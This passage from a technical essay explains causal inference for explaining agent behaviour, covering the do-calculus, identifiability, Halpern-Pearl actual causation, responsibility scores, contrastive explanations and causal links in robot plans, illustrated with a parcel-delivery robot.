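The 0.6 in that sum is the success rate of right turns on a low battery. This robot never turns right when its battery is low, so that rate can't be estimated from its trip logs alone, however long they are.

The effect is still identifiable. Pearl calls an effect identifiable if one can compute it uniquely from any positive distribution of the observed variables that is compatible with the graph, where "positive" means that every combination of values has a probability above zero. The derivation shows which figures an analyst would need but does not guarantee that the log contains them. An agent that always takes the same action in the same state never produces the data to fill such gaps. If the robot ignored its rule at random on one trip in a hundred, the log would eventually provide the missing figure.

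The same gap explains why recordings could not tell the two agents in the grass-and-sand maze apart. In the graph that Déletang and colleagues use, a hidden variable C fixes both the pill's position R and the floor F, and both of these may affect the end T that the agent reaches. The only back-door path is R ← C → F → T. Knowing the floor blocks it, so the effect of moving the pill is:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f)

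In the original mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the term for the other floor, m, is never observed. If the two floors are equally common, the effect is 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × m. Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, the recordings are consistent with any effect between 0.498 and 0.998. Agent A's value of 0.536 and agent B's of 0.996 both lie in that range.

Although the effect was identifiable in theory, the experimenters had to move the pill to find the missing term. The published 0.536 implies that agent A's m was 2 × 0.536 − 0.996, or about 0.08, so the agent rarely reached a pill on the left when the floor pointed right. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the two floors were equally common. The same calculation for a pill on the right gives 2 × 0.473 − 0.987 = −0.04, which is impossible for a probability, so the floors cannot have been exactly equally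 common. If the floor that goes with a left-hand pill had a share of 53%, both missing terms would be about 0.02.

### Hidden causes and completeness

Adjustment requires a record of enough variables to block every back-door path. When a common cause is hidden, the rules sometimes find another way. Pearl's example is smoking (X), tar in the lungs (Z) and cancer (Y), with a hidden genotype U that may cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. He assumes that smoking causes cancer only through tar and that the genotype does not affect tar directly. The effect of smoking on cancer splits into two parts:

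P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | do(x)) P(y | do(x), z)

In the first factor, Rule 2 replaces do(x) with x, because the only back-door path from smoking to tar, X ← U → Y ← Z, has a collider at cancer. In the second factor, Rule 2 turns the observation of tar into an action, and Rule 3 then deletes do(x), since smoking does nothing more once the tar is fixed. That leaves P(y | do(z)), the effect of tar on cancer, and here one can adjust for smoking, which blocks the back-door path Z ← X ← U → Y. The result contains only observable quantities:

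P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

This is the "front-door" formula. It uses a variable that the treatment affects, which textbooks on experiments usually warn against.

The effect of X on Y cannot be identified from observable data when X affects Y directly and the two share a hidden cause. Two models with the same graph and the same observable data but different effects are enough to prove that an effect is not identifiable. If nobody recorded the floor, agents A and B would very nearly be such a pair.

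In 1995 Pearl did not know whether his rules could find every identifiable effect. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2006 that they can, as did Huang and Valtorta independently that year, and Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, regarded the problem as laid "to rest". Huang and Valtorta started from an algorithm that returns a formula for an effect and fails only when the effect is not identifiable. They showed that each of its steps follows from the rules and ordinary probability. So if no derivation exists, the analyst has to record another variable, run an experiment or assume more than the graph, because better statistics or more data of the same kind will not help.

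The result covers only what follows from the graph alone, so an analyst who also knows, for instance, that the equations are linear can sometimes compute effects that the rules cannot derive. It also covers only particular kinds of data. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) confirm the earlier proofs under a formal definition of completeness, which they say the field had lacked, but show that the rules are not complete for arbitrary collections of data. In their counterexample, the analyst has three separate tables, each covering two of four observed variables. The tables and the graph together determine the joint distribution of another pair of the variables, but no sequence of the rules and standard probability steps derives it. An analyst could face a similar problem if different runs of an agent had logged different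 variables.

### Plans with several actions

A plan sets several variables in turn, and in logged data the later actions usually depend on the results of the earlier ones. In *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables*, Pearl and Robins (2013, first presented in 1995) ask how to predict the outcome of a new plan by observing other planners whose reasons we know only in part.

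Their example is the treatment of AIDS patients with bactrim, a drug that prevents a form of pneumonia. A physician chooses a first dose X₁. The patient may then develop pneumonia (Z), and a second physician looks at Z and X₁ before choosing a second dose X₂. The outcome Y is survival. Two variables are hidden: the patient's history of pneumonia, which guided the first physician but nobody recorded, and the patient's immune status, which affects both pneumonia and survival. The plan to be evaluated fixes both doses in advance.

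For the second dose, the analyst has to adjust for pneumonia. Patients with weak immunity get pneumonia more often, and the second physician responds to it, so the dose and survival have a common cause. For the first dose, adjusting for pneumonia would be a mistake, because both the drug and the patient's immune status affect it, which makes it a collider. Patients who fall ill in spite of a high first dose probably have weak immunity, and a comparison among sick patients would therefore make the drug look worse than it is. The formula treats the two doses differently:

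P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ_z P(y | z, x₁, x₂) P(z | x₁)

The weight on each value of Z is its frequency among patients who received the first dose x₁. If 20% of these patients develop pneumonia, compared with 50% of all patients, the weight for pneumonia is 0.2, whereas the ordinary adjustment formula would use 0.5.

Pearl and Robins prove a general version. For each action in the plan, the analyst needs a set of observed variables that the action does not affect. Together with the earlier actions and their sets, this set must block the back-door paths from the action to the outcome. The analyst checks this after deleting the arrows into all later actions, since the plan will fix those actions whatever the original planners would have done. A needlessly large set for an early action can leave no valid set for a later one. Choosing sets with no unnecessary variables avoids this.

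A robot's log can have the same structure as the medical records, because an early turn affects the battery, which affects both the next turn and the delivery. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) extends the approach to dynamic plans, in which later actions depend on what happens along the way.

### Planners and gamblers with hidden causes

A planner that estimates its transition probabilities from a log can choose badly even when the log contains every combination of state and action. Suppose that human operators used to steer the parcel robot. Unlike the robot, they could see whether the ramp was dry, and when the battery was low they took the ramp only if it was dry. If U_Y = 1 means that the ramp is dry, every low-battery climb in the log succeeded. A planner that uses these data will value a right turn on a low battery at 10 and a left turn at 9, so it will turn right. But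 it will do so whether or not the ramp is dry, and will therefore succeed with probability 0.6 and earn 6 on average.

Cannizzaro's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2025), addresses this problem for robots that plan as they go. It extends planning for partially observable MDPs, in which the agent cannot see the whole state, to environments where a hidden variable confounds the effects of actions. Cannizzaro describes the resulting planner as the first of its kind.

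In other cases an agent can use the hidden cause, because its own inclination carries information about it. A standard example in causal reinforcement learning is a casino with two slot machines. The machines sense whether a gambler is drunk and whether their own lights are blinking, and these two things also determine which machine attracts the gambler. Suppose that the four situations are equally common and that the chances of winning are as follows:

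| Situation | Gambler is drawn to | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, lights blinking | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights off | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. When an inspector assigns gamblers to machines at random, each machine pays out 30% of the time. Neither the casino's records nor this experiment gives a reason to prefer one machine, but a gambler who notices which machine is attractive and plays the other wins 45% of the time. The gambler doesn't need to know about the lights or the drink, because the inclination already reflects them.

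The relevant quantity is P(Y_{X=2} = 1 | X = 1), the chance of winning on machine 2 for someone who would have chosen machine 1. Although it is a counterfactual, the inspector could estimate it by asking gamblers which machine they intend to play before assigning them to one. Bareinboim and colleagues base a decision criterion on this idea, in which an agent considers its initial intention before it acts, and they describe a way of randomizing that lets the agent learn the best such policy.

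### The causal hierarchy theorem

Relying on the operators' log led to the wrong answer about the ramp, and the inspector's experiment missed the best way to play. The causal hierarchy theorem generalizes both failures. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states it formally. For a given SCM, a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy "collapses" to a lower one if every SCM that agrees with it about the lower level also agrees with it about the higher. For example, the interventional level collapses if observational data alone would settle the effect of every possible intervention. The theorem is that the SCMs for which any level collapses have measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from a continuous range of models would have zero probability of being one of them.

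"Measure zero" depends on how one measures the space of models. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the result that doesn't depend on this choice. They show that no amount of data could verify statistically that a level has collapsed. Any assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual probabilities from experiments in general is therefore also impossible to verify statistically. This holds even when the order in time of all the variables is known. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about interventions is missing from observational data. In the family of models it studies, this gap grows quadratically with the size of the model, even with unlimited observational data.

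This is consistent with the do-calculus, because the theorem is about what we can learn from data without a graph, and it concerns all the questions at a level taken together. But the graph's assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the data, and Pearl says the basic limitation of his method is that observational studies usually cannot test them. An explanation of an agent based on logs and a graph therefore depends on whether the person who drew the graph was right to leave out arrows.

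### When the rules are needed

Researchers often write "do-calculus" when they mean only the do-operator. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) presents a system that measures how much each agent in a team contributed to the result, and describes it as employing Pearl's do-calculus. The system replaces one agent's actions with those of a baseline policy, runs a causal model forward to see how the other agents respond, and subtracts the new outcome from the actual one. This procedure uses interventions, but it doesn't use any of the three rules of do-calculus to rewrite an expression.

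With a faithful simulator, researchers can intervene directly and don't need the do-calculus. Déletang and colleagues, for example, could have placed the pill at random and counted how often each agent went left, without using the adjustment formula. MACIE, however, learns both the graph and the equations of its causal model from a log of the agents' interactions, so whether the model predicts interventions correctly is a question of identifiability. If two agents responded to a signal missing from the log, or if one of them never deviated from its usual action, the model could make confident but wrong predictions. Applying the rules of the do-calculus to an assumed graph would at least show which contributions could in principle be calculated from the log.

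The rules of the do-calculus are most useful when an analyst has logs but no simulator. For example, nobody can rerun a year of deliveries by a fleet of robots with the same customers and weather. But if the analyst can draw a plausible causal graph, they can use the rules to find out whether the logs are enough to answer a question and, if not, what else to record.

The three rules also help when researchers cannot intervene on the variable they want to study. Pearl considers researchers who want to know how cholesterol affects heart disease but can control only diet. Diet can stand in for cholesterol if it affects the heart only through cholesterol, and if the effect of cholesterol is identifiable once the experimenter controls diet. Someone who can edit what an agent sees but not what it remembers is in a similar position. The rules also apply when an experiment takes place in one setting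 and the question concerns another, as when an analyst tests a robot in simulation and wants to predict its behaviour in a real building. *External Validity* (2015) uses them to separate the interventions from the variables that represent differences between the two settings. Some "do" terms can remain, because the aim is to combine experimental results from one setting with observations from the other.

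## Actual causes, responsibility and explanation

The do-calculus deals with general effects, such as how often parcels arrive when we make the robot turn right. A manager who asks why the robot came back to base at ten o'clock this morning is asking about a single event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years. The second claim is about an actual cause, an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Explaining one decision of an agent requires claims about actual causes, which have proved hard to define.

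### The but-for test

Under the but-for test used by lawyers, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. In an SCM, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and setting X to some other value, with the background variables unchanged, would have prevented the outcome. The parcel robot's low battery was a but-for cause of its left turn at the junction, because with a high battery it would have turned right.

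Under a second rule, the robot returns to base if its battery is low or its path is blocked. Let B = 1 if the battery is low, K = 1 if the path is blocked and R = 1 if the robot returns, so that R = 1 whenever B or K is 1. This morning both were 1. With a charged battery, the robot would still have returned because of the blocked path, and with a clear path it would still have returned because of the low battery. So neither the low battery nor the blocked path passes the but-for test, although nothing else made the robot return. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

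The statement "the battery was low or the path was blocked" passes the test, but an either/or answer is of little use to someone who knows that both were true and asks what caused the return.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Judea Pearl published a definition meant to handle such cases in 2001. They revised it in Halpern and Pearl (2008), *Causes and Explanations*, whose journal version appeared in 2005. Their idea is that an outcome may depend on one of its causes only under a contingency, meaning a hypothetical change to other variables. In the 2005 definition, X = x, which may be one fact or several together, is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

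- AC1: X = x and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: One can divide the model's variables into a group Z that contains X and a group W, and find values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that
  - (a) setting X to x′ and W to w′ prevents the outcome;
  - (b) with X at its actual value x, the outcome still happens when we set any of the variables in W to their values in w′, even if we also hold any of the variables in Z at their actual values.
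- AC3: No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b) requires that the contingency does not itself prevent the outcome. AC3 excludes irrelevant details from the cause. Without it, dropping a lit match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

To test whether the low battery is a cause, we put K in W and set it to 0, which clears the path. With a charged battery, the robot carries on, so AC2(a) holds. With a low battery, it returns whether or not we clear the path, so AC2(b) holds. The low battery is therefore a cause of the return, and the same argument shows that the blocked path is too.

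Halpern's 2015 definition keeps AC1 and AC3 but changes AC2, which now requires that setting X to x′, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, prevents the outcome. AC2(b) then follows automatically. Because the path was in fact blocked, we may no longer clear it when we test the battery. The robot then returns whatever the battery level, so the low battery alone is not a cause. If we change both facts, the robot carries on, and neither change is enough alone, so the pair is the cause and each fact is part of it.

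A robot that returned only when both conditions held would have the same causal graph, but its equation for R would be different:

| Test | Returns if either condition holds | Returns only if both hold |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither fact is a cause | Each fact is a cause |
| 2005 definition | Each fact is a cause | Each fact is a cause |
| 2015 definition | The pair is the cause | Each fact is a cause |

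Halpern sees advantages in both definitions. The 2005 definition matches the ordinary habit of calling each fact a cause, while the 2015 definition distinguishes the two robots. The distinction matters for preventing the next return, because a technician who hears that the low battery caused the return may charge it and find that the robot still comes back. Halpern also suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under the 2015 definition.

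### Degrees of responsibility

Under the 2005 definition, the low battery is a cause whether the robot needs one reason to return or two. *Responsibility and blame*, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, adds a score that distinguishes these cases. A cause's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. A fact that is not a cause scores 0.

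For the robot that returns for either reason, one other fact has to change before its return depends on the battery, so k = 1 and the low battery and the blocked path each have responsibility 1/2. For the robot that needs both reasons, k = 0 and each has responsibility 1. In a 17–2 vote, seven others on the winning side would have to switch before one winning voter's choice decided the result, so each of the 17 has responsibility 1/8.

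These scores need not add up to 1, and they do not measure moral guilt. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, based on what an agent knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows who. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten bears a tenth of the blame. Tim Miller's survey of research on how people explain things, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports experiments in which responsibility scores predicted people's judgements of responsibility better than rival models did.

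### When a backup would have done the same

The but-for test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause acts and another would have acted in its absence. Suppose the robot has two controllers. The main one orders a return when the battery is low, and the backup orders a return only if the main one has not. This morning the main controller gave the order. Had it failed, the backup would have given the order and the robot would have returned anyway. Preemption differs from overdetermination because only one of the two potential causes acted.

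Let M = 1 if the main controller gives an order, S = 1 if the backup is switched on, and O = 1 if the backup gives an order. Then:

- O ← 1 if S = 1 and M = 0; otherwise 0
- R ← 1 if M = 1 or O = 1; otherwise 0

The actual values are M = 1, S = 1, O = 0 and R = 1. To apply the 2015 definition, we freeze O at 0 and set M to 0. The robot then does not return, so the main controller's order was a cause. Switching off the backup makes no difference to the return, whichever variables we freeze, so the fact that the backup was on was not a cause.

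The 2005 definition gives the same results, but it needs AC2(b) to rule out the backup as a cause. If we silence the main controller, the robot's return depends on the backup. However, AC2(b) also requires the robot to return when we silence the main controller and hold O at its actual value of 0, and the robot does not return in that case.

Both results depend on the variable O. If the model contained only M, S and R, with R = 1 whenever M or S is 1, the two controllers would be interchangeable. Halpern and Pearl discuss an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. They conclude that, in general, arguing that one event was the cause and another was not requires a variable whose value depends on which event caused the outcome. In a shooting, it might be the side on which the bullet entered. For the robot, it is a log entry that records which controller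 issued the command.

### Explanation depends on the listener

A cause of the robot's return is not always an explanation of it, since the person asking may already know about it. In the second part of their work, Halpern and Pearl (2008), *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation relative to a listener, whose knowledge they represent as the set of situations that the listener considers possible. X = x explains an outcome to that listener if:

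- EX1: the outcome occurs in all of these situations;
- EX2: in every one of them where X = x is true, X = x meets AC1 and AC2;
- EX3: no smaller part of X = x meets EX2;
- EX4: X = x is true in some of the situations and false in others.

EX1 means that the listener accepts that the event happened, and EX4 means that the explanation is news.

A passer-by sees the robot return and knows that it returns whenever its battery is low or its path is blocked. For all the passer-by knows, only the battery was low, only the path was blocked, or both were true. Under the 2005 definition, the low battery is a cause of the return in the two situations where it occurs, and the battery is not low in the third. "The battery was low" therefore explains the return to the passer-by. A technician who has been watching the battery gauge considers only situations in which the battery was low, so EX4 fails and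 the same statement does not explain the return to the technician.

A third person might know that the battery was low but not know the rule "return whenever the battery is low", so an explanation for them needs to include the rule. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by extending their definition to listeners who are unsure of the causal model, and an explanation can then include part of the model. In an example they take from Peter Gärdenfors, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear that he worked with it.

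This account of explanation can use other definitions of cause, but the choice affects what counts as an explanation. If we put Halpern's 2015 version of AC2 into EX2 and change nothing else, "the battery was low" no longer explains the return for the passer-by, because it is only part of a cause in the situation where both conditions held.

Many everyday explanations fall slightly short of EX2. Suppose someone explains Victoria's tan by saying that she went to the Canary Islands. She might have had bad weather there and used a tanning salon, in which case the holiday was not the cause. If the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation with goodness 0.9. They also define explanatory power, which reflects how likely the fact was to cause the outcome, judged before the listener knew of the outcome. Oxygen has little explanatory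 power for a forest fire, because oxygen is nearly always present and fires are rare. A falling barometer has no explanatory power for rain, even if it predicts rain well. More powerful explanations tend to be more specific and therefore less probable, and Halpern and Pearl offer no rule for balancing power against probability.

### Why this rather than that?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. A journalist reportedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. In a contrastive question, "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, which did not.

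Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition. According to Lipton, an answer must point to a difference: something that helped to cause P and has no counterpart among the events that led to Q's not happening. Miller puts this in terms of SCMs. The pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive cause of a fact and a foil if:

- X = x is at least part of an actual cause of the fact;
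- the foil did not happen;
- in some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = y is at least part of a cause of the foil;
- x and y differ for every variable in X;
- no larger set of variables meets these conditions.

In Miller's example, a program that identifies small animals in images classifies one image as a bee, and the user asks why it did not classify it as a fly. In the program's simple model, both animals have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. All five features are causes of the classification, but only the stinger and the number of wings belong in the answer to the user's question.

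The robot's returning rather than carrying on has two contrastive causes: the battery was low rather than charged, and the path was blocked rather than clear. Miller proves that changing everything in a consistent set of all the contrastive causes brings about the foil, and here changing both makes the robot carry on.

Lipton argues that "why P and not Q?" requires a fuller answer than "why P rather than Q?". He is replying to the objection that the two questions mean the same thing, so the second needs no theory of its own. To explain both that the image shows a bee and that it does not show a fly, one would need all the causes of each. Someone who knows only that the animal has four wings can still explain why it is a bee rather than a fly. Answering the "rather than" question therefore leaves less for the explainer to find out and the listener to take in.

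Miller also covers questions that compare two real events, such as "why did the robot return today when it carried on yesterday?" *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) calls these bi-factual questions, as opposed to counterfactual ones, in which the foil never happened. The two events may come from different versions of a program, in which case the answer can be a changed equation, such as a rule about blocked paths that last night's update added.

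Miller turns a contrastive cause into an explanation by adding conditions like EX1 to EX4. For example, if the listener already knows that the animal has a stinger, the answer is the number of wings.

### Explanations that someone can act on

People often ask about a past decision because they want a different one next time. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) defines explanations for this purpose and illustrates them with an imaginary bank. The bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income, and customers with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box.

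Every customer with a box gets a loan, so a program trained on the bank's records could learn to predict a loan for any applicant who has a box. As advice, "take out a box" would be absurd, because doing so does nothing for the application. An explanation that guides action has to state what would suffice for a loan if the customer brought it about, and Beckers distinguishes three senses of "suffice":

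- Weak sufficiency: setting X to x guarantees the outcome as long as nobody intervenes on anything else.
- Direct sufficiency: setting X to x guarantees the outcome whatever happens to the other variables.
- Strong sufficiency: setting X to x guarantees the outcome as long as nobody interferes with a named set of variables that carry the effect.

Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient, since they produce savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000. But an applicant who hears that these two figures are enough might spend 20,000 of the savings. The total would then drop to 150,000, and the bank would refuse the loan. A strongly sufficient explanation avoids this by adding "provided that you leave your savings alone".

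In Beckers's account, an actual cause is roughly a factor in a good sufficient explanation, where at least one other value of that factor would not have made the explanation better. Many methods for explaining AI decisions assume that the inputs do not affect one another. Beckers shows that several quite different causal notions become indistinguishable under this assumption, which may be why their differences have received little attention. The definitions require a complete and deterministic causal model of the world in which the person will act. The bank's program does not contain such a model, because its formula omits the effect of income on savings.

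### Objections to the definitions

Whether something is a cause depends on the modeller's choice of variables. Halpern and Pearl discuss an engineer who switches a train to the right-hand track, when both tracks lead to the same station. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival if one variable records which track the train takes, but it is a cause if each track has its own variable. The choice of variables can also change responsibility scores. If the modeller replaces the variable "the path was blocked" with separate variables for two obstacles, either of which would have blocked the path, the battery's responsibility for the robot's return falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

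Halpern and Pearl regard this as a strength. The model with two variables allows for a broken track, so it describes a different story, and under their definition the argument becomes one about which story is right. This is a good answer when the parties can inspect the model and dispute it. It is less reassuring when the company that built an agent also chooses the variables and publishes only the conclusion. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes the related point that causal claims about neural networks require assumptions about confounders, measurement and the type of model that are often hard to satisfy. Anyone with the code can at least check whether the robot's backup controller waits for the main one.

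Another objection is that counterexamples have forced repeated revisions of the definition. If A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun, the 2001 definition wrongly counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death. The 2005 definition corrected this, but in a 17–2 vote with a third candidate who receives no votes, it counts the two people who voted for the runner-up as causes of the winner's victory. If eight of the winner's supporters switched to the third candidate, one of the runner-up's voters could produce a tie by doing the same. By the formula above, that voter would have responsibility 1/9, nearly as much as someone who voted for the winner. The 2015 definition does not count these two voters as causes.

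Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition correct and hopes only to show that one is useful. All three versions accept as a cause any single fact that passes the but-for test, so they disagree only about more complicated cases. But engineers deliberately build redundant triggers and backups into machines, so these cases will be common in explanations of robots. Long histories of actions cause further difficulties. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, object that SCMs lack a proper treatment of time and do not distinguish actions from their effects. They offer a definition for recorded sequences of actions, which removes the opening part of the sequence, drops any later actions that have become impossible, and checks whether the goal still comes about. They do not consider it strictly better than the alternatives, and it still handles outcomes of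 the form "this or that" awkwardly.

People's causal judgements also seem to depend on what is normal. Suppose that a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and that an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. All three versions make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because without it the poison would have been fatal. Most people disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls such mismatches a serious defect and concludes that structural equations are not enough on their own. He proposes ranking situations by how normal they are and ignoring contingencies less normal than what happened. This rules out the contingency in which the coffee contains poison but no antidote, because it contradicts the story.

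This remedy can exclude causes we want to keep. Under the 2015 definition, showing that the main controller caused the robot's return required considering a case in which the main controller was silent and the backup, though switched on, gave no order. That case is also abnormal, so a ranking that excluded it would prevent us from identifying the main controller as a cause. Someone also has to supply the ranking. A machine's specification is a reasonable place to start, but people who disagree about what the robot ought to do may then disagree about what caused its behaviour.

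Finally, causes are hard to compute. With 20 other variables, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, sets to consider freezing. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single fact is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. One can check a proposed set quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every model. The 2005 definition is harder still, because AC2(b) requires a further search through subsets for each proposed contingency. These results concern the worst case, and the robot's three variables pose no difficulty. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) studies classes of models in which the problem is tractable, and other researchers have developed algorithms for MDPs.

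## Why a step is in a plan

To apply a definition of actual cause to a robot, someone first has to write a causal model. A classical planner already has a model of what its actions do. It lists each action's preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action, and its effects, which are facts that hold after it. All other facts stay the same. The parcel robot might have an action "hand over parcel". Its preconditions are that the parcel is on board and the robot is at the customer's door, and its effect is that the customer has the parcel. The goal is also a set of facts.

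### Causal links

Suppose action A comes before action B in a plan. The triple (A, e, B) is a causal link if the fact e is an effect of A and a precondition of B, and no action between them makes e false. If loading the parcel puts it on board, and nothing takes it off before the handover, then (load parcel, parcel on board, hand over parcel) is a causal link. A link can also begin at the initial state, if e was true from the start, or end at the goal, if e is a goal fact.

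Planning researchers first used causal links to find and check plans whose steps were only partly ordered. Programs that explain plans can recover these links from a finished plan by tracing each precondition back to the nearest earlier action that produces it, which takes little computing time. Links recovered this way describe the plan but not the alternatives the planner considered.

Several explanation systems turn each causal link into a sentence of the form "The robot does A to achieve e, which enables B". Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, show that such sentences can misstate a step's purpose even in very simple plans. In one example, a robot has to serve someone a coke and also keep a coke in the fridge, which has room for only one. It serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Refilling requires an empty fridge, so there is a causal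 link from serving to refilling. The standard sentence is therefore "The robot serves coke to empty the fridge, which enables refilling it", or, in shortened form, "The robot serves coke in order to refill the fridge".

The empty fridge is an unwanted side effect of serving the coke, and refilling the fridge corrects it. Preferring links that end at the goal would avoid the odd sentence here, because serving the coke also achieves the goal that the person has a coke. It would not help if the robot's goal were to get paid for serving, because then neither of the links from serving would end at the goal.

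Sometimes the causal link that an explanation needs does not exist. For example, a robot passes close to a person, which violates a social norm, and then apologizes. The robot can apologize at any time, so the apology has no preconditions and no causal link connects it to the passing. An explanation built from causal links therefore cannot include the obvious reason for the apology, which is that the robot violated a norm.

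Chaining links can also produce false explanations. Turning on a coffee machine enables pressing its button, and pressing the button produces coffee, so we can reasonably say that one turns on the machine to get coffee. Programs that summarize long plans rely on such shortcuts. In the coke plan, however, serving the coke empties the fridge, which enables refilling it, and refilling puts coke in the fridge. Chaining these links gives "serving coke achieves there being coke in the fridge", although serving takes coke out of the fridge.

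### Facts that demand an action

Lindner and Olz repair the first two failures by distinguishing facts that make an action possible from facts that make it necessary. Their counterfactual test takes the state just before action B and changes a fact e to its opposite, keeping all other facts the same. If some subset of the steps after B, in their original order, would reach the goal from the changed state, then e demands B. A precondition of B that does not demand B only enables it.

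After the robot serves the coke, the person has a coke and the fridge is empty. The next step in the plan is to refill the fridge. If "the fridge is empty" were changed to "there is coke in the fridge", both goal facts would hold without any further step. The refilling step is therefore in the plan because the fridge is empty.

At the start of the plan, there is coke in the fridge and the person has none. If we take away the coke in the fridge, the only step after serving is refilling, which does not give the person a coke. The coke in the fridge therefore only enables the serving. If we suppose that the person already has a coke, the goal already holds, so the person's lack of a coke demands the serving. The explanation becomes "Serving the coke leaves the fridge empty, which requires refilling it." The test also connects the apology to the passing, even though the violation is not a precondition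 of the apology, because the robot would not have needed to apologize if passing had not violated the norm.

Changing the fact resembles Pearl's do-operator, since it sets one fact regardless of the actions that produced it. The intervention changes the modelled state of the world partway through the plan. The planner does not run again, so an action is "required" only relative to the remaining steps of this plan.

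The result also depends on the goal, even when the action and its effects are the same. Suppose a robot carries a chair from an office to a hallway. If the goal is to have the chair in the hallway, the fact that it starts in the office only enables the move. If the goal is to get the chair out of the office, the same fact makes the move necessary.

Lindner and Olz tried the method on a robot that had to enter a lab without leaving the neighbouring office exposed to noise. The robot asked a person to open the lab door, drove through and asked the person to close it. To explain the last request, it cited the earlier opening of the door, which had let in the noise. Computing the links and sentences took 120 milliseconds. Longer plans could take much longer to explain, because the program may have to try every combination of the remaining steps. Lindner and Olz prove that deciding whether a fact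 demands an action is NP-complete.

The door example also shows a weakness of changing one fact at a time. If we make only "the door is closed" false, the door is open but the office is still protected from noise, which the robot's actions can never bring about. A state that the robot could reach would give the same answer here, but the definition does not guarantee that this is always so. Lindner and Olz also leave open when it is safe to chain links and which action to cite when an outcome is overdetermined.

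### Replanning under a constraint

Links and demands show what a step contributes to a plan, but not why the plan contains that step rather than another. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. All but 17 fitted one of seven patterns of the form "why A rather than B?". The most common pattern, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan rather than absent from it. Another 35 were about why the plan used one action rather than another in a given state. In the 75, B is just the absence of the action, so calling these questions contrastive may reflect the researchers' classification as much as what the participants had in mind.

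Krarup and colleagues answer such a question by turning the foil into a constraint φ. They combine φ with the planning problem Π to make a restricted problem, Π × φ, whose plans all solve Π and satisfy φ. The same planner solves the restricted problem, and the user compares the new plan with the original. To force an action into the plan, for example, the software adds a new fact, "this action has happened", to the action's effects and to the goal.

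In a warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. In the original plan, Jerry carries both while Tom prepares the shelves, and the work takes 20.003 units of time. Tom visits the shelf where the second pallet stands, so a user might ask why Tom does not load it. If the planner has to include that action, the new plan takes 23.502 units. A robot cannot prepare a shelf while holding a pallet, so in the new plan Tom prepares the destination first and then returns for the pallet. The comparison suggests that Jerry carries the second pallet because having Tom carry it would take about 3.5 units longer.

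Adding the constraint is an intervention on the planning problem. In an SCM of the planning process, the plan would be a variable that the planner computes from the problem and the available time. Replanning sets the problem to Π × φ and leaves the planner unchanged. The other steps can then adapt to the constraint, which they could not do if one step were replaced and the rest of the plan kept. The result supports claims about what this planner would have produced under the constraint, but supports claims about the warehouse only if the model of the warehouse is accurate. It does not show how the search arrived at the original plan, and Krarup and colleagues accept that their explanations do not cover the planning process.

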